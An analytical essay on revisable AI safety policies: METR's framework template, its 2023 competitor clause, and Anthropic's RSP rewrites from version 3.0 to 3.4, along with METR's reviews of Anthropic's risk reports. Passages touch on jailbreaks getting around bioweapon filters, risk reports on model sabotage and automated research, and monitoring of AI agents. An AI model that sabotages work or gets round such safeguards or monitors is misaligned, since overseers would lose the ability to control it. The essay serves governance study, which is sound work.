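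This is much more detailed than most of the twelve provisions. But unlike Anthropic's May 2025 provision, the section on updating doesn't name anyone who must approve a change, and it doesn't require publication before the change takes effect. The template also treats changes that weaken the framework the same as changes that strengthen it. In its 2023 post, METR asked companies not to make changes in a rushed or opaque way, but a company using the template could still adopt a new version quickly and show the public only a summary.

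These gaps are only weak evidence of what METR wants. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, and on its index of policies it describes its example frameworks as "illustrative only".

METR wrote the template in April 2025 from the third draft of the Code and has revised it once, in August, to match the final text. According to its change log, METR removed a requirement to define acceptable risk in advance and reduced the requirements for public transparency. It also added requirements, including one to give evaluators the most capable version of a model along with its reasoning traces. The update thus weakened some commitments and strengthened others, but METR's examples in *Common Elements* mention only changes that strengthen commitments.

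## Why does METR want policies to be revisable, and does the argument hold?

METR's 2023 post contains three reasons for letting a company change its safety policy, though no section is devoted to them. One is that the science behind the first thresholds was immature, as METR admitted. A company needs to be able to replace a test that turns out to miss real dangers or flag ones that don't exist.

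METR also saw the policies as a testbed for regulation. It thought companies could experiment with tests and protections "quickly and flexibly", so that later versions would be better.

The third reason is competition. METR suggested its escape clause because safety policies might increase the risk if they let the least careful companies take the lead.

The first two reasons are about what a company knows. New evidence may show that a threshold is too high or too low, so these reasons can support either tightening or loosening a policy. The argument from competition supports only loosening, and METR attached many more conditions to it.

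### The limits METR set

METR asked only that policy changes in general not happen in a "rushed or opaque way". It didn't say how much notice companies should give or whom they should consult, and it didn't rule out changes that weaken a policy.

A company that wants to use a competitor clause must do much more. It must believe that other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it continues scaling, it must keep working with governments on immediate limits on all developers, including itself. It must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe". It must also say clearly that the catastrophic risks are immediate and that its own systems contribute to them.

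Few companies would want to tell a government this, so the duty to disclose also discourages them from invoking the clause lightly. But the duty applies only to companies that invoke the clause, and a company can get the same freedom by rewriting its policy through the ordinary update procedure, without declaring anything unsafe.

### Can a company bind itself to a policy it can rewrite?

A threshold barely restricts a company until one of its models gets close to it. At that point the company has the most to gain from changing the rule, so a commitment it can rewrite may fail just when it is needed.

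Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pressed this objection in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay defending Anthropic's latest rewrite of its policy. Habryka compared the RSP to a website's privacy policy. If a site promised never to share its users' private messages, then used a clause that let it change the policy and shared them all a week later, its users would rightly feel deceived, even though they could have read the clause. Habryka also said that Anthropic employees had presented the RSP as a firm commitment more than a dozen times, and had told people to hold the company to its thresholds.

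Karnofsky's main reply is that a policy can drive safety work without being ironclad. Missing a standard that a company has publicly linked to safety is embarrassing, and people inside the company will work hard to avoid it. His best example is the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to build the filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and get partners that serve its models to run the filters too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not be as resistant to jailbreaks as they are now without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

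Habryka was less impressed, guessing that about ten hours of effort would still get around any model's safeguards, a small obstacle for someone seriously trying to build a weapon. But Habryka had spent only about five hours on the question, and acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had needed many months to produce a jailbreak that worked on any request.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the filters, they are an easy case, because the burden on Anthropic was manageable. He largely accepts the objection for more burdensome commitments. He doesn't believe that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

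He does dispute that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year. That is a real obstacle to revision, but it came from inside the company, and a company in more of a hurry could presumably move faster.

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier comments Habryka had quoted, replied that he had said only that the RSP made clear when Anthropic would pause. He thought it did, and he considered whether Anthropic might later change those conditions a separate question. He added that RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. This explains why a revisable policy made sense in 2023, but it is a weaker argument for relying on one today.

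A company could partly meet the objection by adopting a rule that it may not cross an existing threshold until it has published a new policy and given outsiders time to scrutinise it. It could still loosen its commitments, but not at the last minute. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made a similar promise to define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. It dropped the promise in March 2025 because it would add "unnecessary complexity", according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A company can delete a rule like this as easily as any other, so a regulator or some other outside body would probably need to enforce it.

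### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the stricter requirements are now recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that one of these is security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic also dropped its promise to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could automate the work of its junior researchers. It kept the level 3 safeguards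 that were already in place.

Anthropic added three things:

- **A safety roadmap.** This is a public list of goals on which Anthropic will grade its own progress. The goals are not hard commitments. They include "moonshot" research into information security, and central records of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft.
- **Risk reports.** Anthropic will publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.
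- **External review.** This is compulsory only if a model could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public report.

Under its new commitments about competitors, Anthropic will still delay development in two cases. The first is if it has a model that powerful, no rival is close, and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if its rivals can all make such an argument, in which case it will delay to match their safety measures. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rivals are careless, which is the case METR worried about in 2023.

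### Was Anthropic learning from experience?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests had produced ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The ambiguous results are good evidence for METR's point about immature science. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

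Karnofsky argues that the old policy also distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a serious argument for revising the policy, since a threshold is of little use if everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that no model has crossed it.

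It is harder to argue that Anthropic had to learn from experience that its security requirements were unattainable. Habryka had told Anthropic employees for years that they could not protect model weights from state-backed hackers, and says almost all of them dismissed the warning. Karnofsky had thought such security unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon, but had supported making it a goal anyway and working out later what to do. At least part of the rewrite corrected a promise that some of its supporters had always doubted, and METR's arguments from immature science and experiment don't really cover that.

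Accounts of the main motive also differ. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. An executive told TIME much the same, Semafor reported. Karnofsky gives design flaws as the main reason, but considers both accounts honest.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They liked it more after studying it closely. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the commitment and later used its competitor clause, or dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. But the new policy also lets Anthropic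 justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals, so that temptation remains.

They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

### The rewrite against METR's limits

Karnofsky and his colleagues at Anthropic worked on the rewrite for a year, and he collected private feedback on previews, but the public had no chance to comment on them. The change log dates version 3.0 to 24 February, the day Anthropic announced it. That seems inconsistent with the previous version's promise to publish changes before they took effect, a promise that version 3.0 relaxed.

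Anthropic was fairly open about its reasons and admitted which of its hopes had failed. However, its announcement doesn't mention pausing, although Karnofsky calls the move away from an implied commitment to pause the biggest change in the new version. In the change log, Anthropic only calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. It is clearer in the policy's introduction, where it writes that its previous RSP had committed it to keeping risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description leaves out the old competitor clause, and it supports the critics who say that Anthropic had presented the commitment as unconditional.

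The duty METR proposed, to declare scaling unsafe, did not apply because Anthropic never invoked its competitor clause. Karnofsky doesn't think the catastrophic risk from today's models is high, and Anthropic says it has not yet had to choose between pausing and losing ground to reckless rivals. The table compares what METR asked of a company facing that choice with what version 3.0 would require of Anthropic.

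| | METR's 2023 post | Anthropic's RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Exhaust them first, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Report what advocacy it has done |
| Admission | Immediate catastrophic risks, including from its own systems | Significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own share is small |
| Employees | Tell them that its scaling is no longer safe | Share the unredacted risk report with regular-clearance staff |
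| Board | Tell it the same | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Authorities | Tell them the same | No separate notice, but a public report, possibly redacted |

Anthropic's approval rule is stricter than anything METR asked for. Anthropic's other requirements are mostly weaker, and the biggest difference is that the company no longer has to try all other options first. Karnofsky would now soften METR's wording about "unacceptably high" and "immediate" risk, because he expects a long period in which nobody can show that the risk is low or that it is high. He also doubts that invoking a clause would alarm anyone. METR's post still has the original wording.

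The new policy falls further short on substance. METR's 2023 list of components includes being prepared to pause when protections fall behind, but Anthropic now promises this only in the two situations involving competitors. METR never said a revised policy had to keep everything on the list, so a company can follow its advice on making changes and still end up with a policy that METR would not have called good in 2023.

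Anthropic has kept revising its policy, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July 2026 after four updates in less than five months. These updates both strengthened and weakened the policy. In April, Anthropic said it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it restricted access to the fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees.

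The July version also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the new definition, a model would not cross the threshold merely by keeping progress from slowing. The threshold helps determine when external review is compulsory, so redefining it changed that requirement too.

### METR's response and its reviews

When the rewrite came out, Chris Painter of METR liked its emphasis on transparent risk reporting and publicly verifiable roadmaps but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed line, a company might accept a little more danger at each step and never reach a point that forced it to stop. Painter also took the rewrite as a sign that Anthropic thought it needed to enter "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were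 not keeping up with the models. These are Painter's views, and METR's later reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports, not its policy.

In March, METR (2026) published the first review, which covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that report before version 3.0 of its policy, so it was already letting METR examine its work before the policy changed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the first risk report under version 3.0. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

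METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still have been large. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research.

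Outside review worked here in that METR found a misreported result and expected Anthropic to correct it. It was also slow, since METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May, and its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

The review was less independent than the kind Anthropic's policy describes, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement and that Anthropic could veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to end the general veto.

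The two organisations also have older ties. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of RSPs and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. In June, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Karnofsky acknowledges that impartial reviewers are also hard to find because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to them. None of this shows that METR was lenient with Anthropic, and the May review suggests it was not.

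The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an external review when Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. He thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.
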